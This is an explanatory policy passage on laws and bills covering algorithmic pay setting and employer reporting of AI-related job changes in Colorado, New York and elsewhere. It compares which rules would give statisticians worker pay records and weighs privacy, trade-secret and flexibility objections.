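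A fare based on a trip's distance would probably have been legal under this rule, but a lower offer to a driver who had accepted low fares in the past probably would not. Workers could also have asked for the data and challenged mistakes in it. The bill passed the Senate 19–15 and the House 41–23, but the governor vetoed it on 2 June 2026, according to Colorado General Assembly's *Prohibit Surveillance Price & Wage Setting* (2026). The summary there still calls the bill an "act", which could mislead someone who reads only the summary.

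Colorado did enact a separate law on automated decisions, which takes effect in January 2027. MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year* (2026) reports that employers will have to tell applicants and employees when an automated system is used and explain any adverse outcome.

New York's bill concerns the wider labour market. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would apply to publicly traded companies and to businesses with more than 50 employees. Every March they would give the state estimates for the previous calendar year of how many employees, wholly or partly because of AI,

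- lost their jobs or had their hours cut
- joined the company or had their hours increased.

Employers would also estimate how many vacated positions they had decided not to fill because of AI. The bill would therefore cover both cuts in hours and decisions not to hire, but the data would not show how many hours each person lost or whether the cuts were temporary.

The figures would arrive too late to be an early warning. The state would have 120 days after the March deadline to publish totals by industry, region and business size. If an employer cut hours in January 2026, the public might not see the effect until the end of June 2027.

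The Business Council of New York State makes the employers' case against the bill in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, arguing that businesses can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of economic conditions or routine restructuring. The objection has some force, since economists with millions of payroll records still disagree about AI's effect. An employer's estimate could also depend on whether it wanted to appear innovative or avoid blame for job losses.

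Both chambers passed the bill, and in early September lawmakers were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to act on it, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). She has until the end of the year to sign or veto it, the National Law Review (2026) reports. In November she signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 in a batch, according to Clark's *Full list* (2026). As of early December, it was unclear whether this bill was among them.

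### Who would receive pay records?

To measure income volatility, statisticians need pay records that follow the same worker from month to month. None of these rules would routinely give them such records.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Information it provides | Individual pay records over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City driver rules | In force | Trip, session and location data, for the regulator | The regulator could perhaps build them |
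| New York City courier rules | In force | Monthly reports for the city, weekly pay statements for couriers | Couriers have their own, and the city publishes averages |
| Seattle delivery floor | In force | Researchers relied on Gridwise's private data | Not from the pay rule itself |
| EU directive | Four countries met the deadline | Explanations of automated systems, for workers | No |
| ILO Convention 193 | Binding only where ratified | Information about pay and automated systems, for workers | No |
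| Colorado HB26-1210 | Vetoed | Workers could have requested data about themselves | No |
| New York reporting bill | Uncertain | Yearly estimates from employers | No |

New York City's driver rules come closest. Uber and Lyft must report when a driver became unavailable and why, including whether the company was managing the supply of drivers. Combined with trip records, this could show whether a low-earning week was the driver's choice or the result of a lockout. Researchers could also collect the couriers' weekly statements from volunteers, as the Oxford group did with Uber's files.

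Data as detailed as New York's raises serious privacy concerns. The regulator receives each vehicle's position at least once a minute while the driver is available for trips, and this record could reveal where a driver lives even without a name. Statisticians could study income volatility without locations, using only a permanent code for each worker and their monthly hours, jobs and pay.

Companies also worry about trade secrets. The Business Council argues that New York's bill could expose trade secrets even if the state published only totals, because employers would have to describe how they use AI. Monthly pay totals would reveal much less about a pay formula than a record of every job offer would.

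The companies' strongest objection to pay floors is that they reduce workers' flexibility. Employers' representatives also asked for more flexible rules during the ILO negotiations. An and colleagues accept that raising couriers' pay may require barriers to entry, which would undermine the freedom to work at any time. New York's waiting lists support this point. The objection is weak against data rules, because reporting workers' earnings would not stop anyone from logging in.
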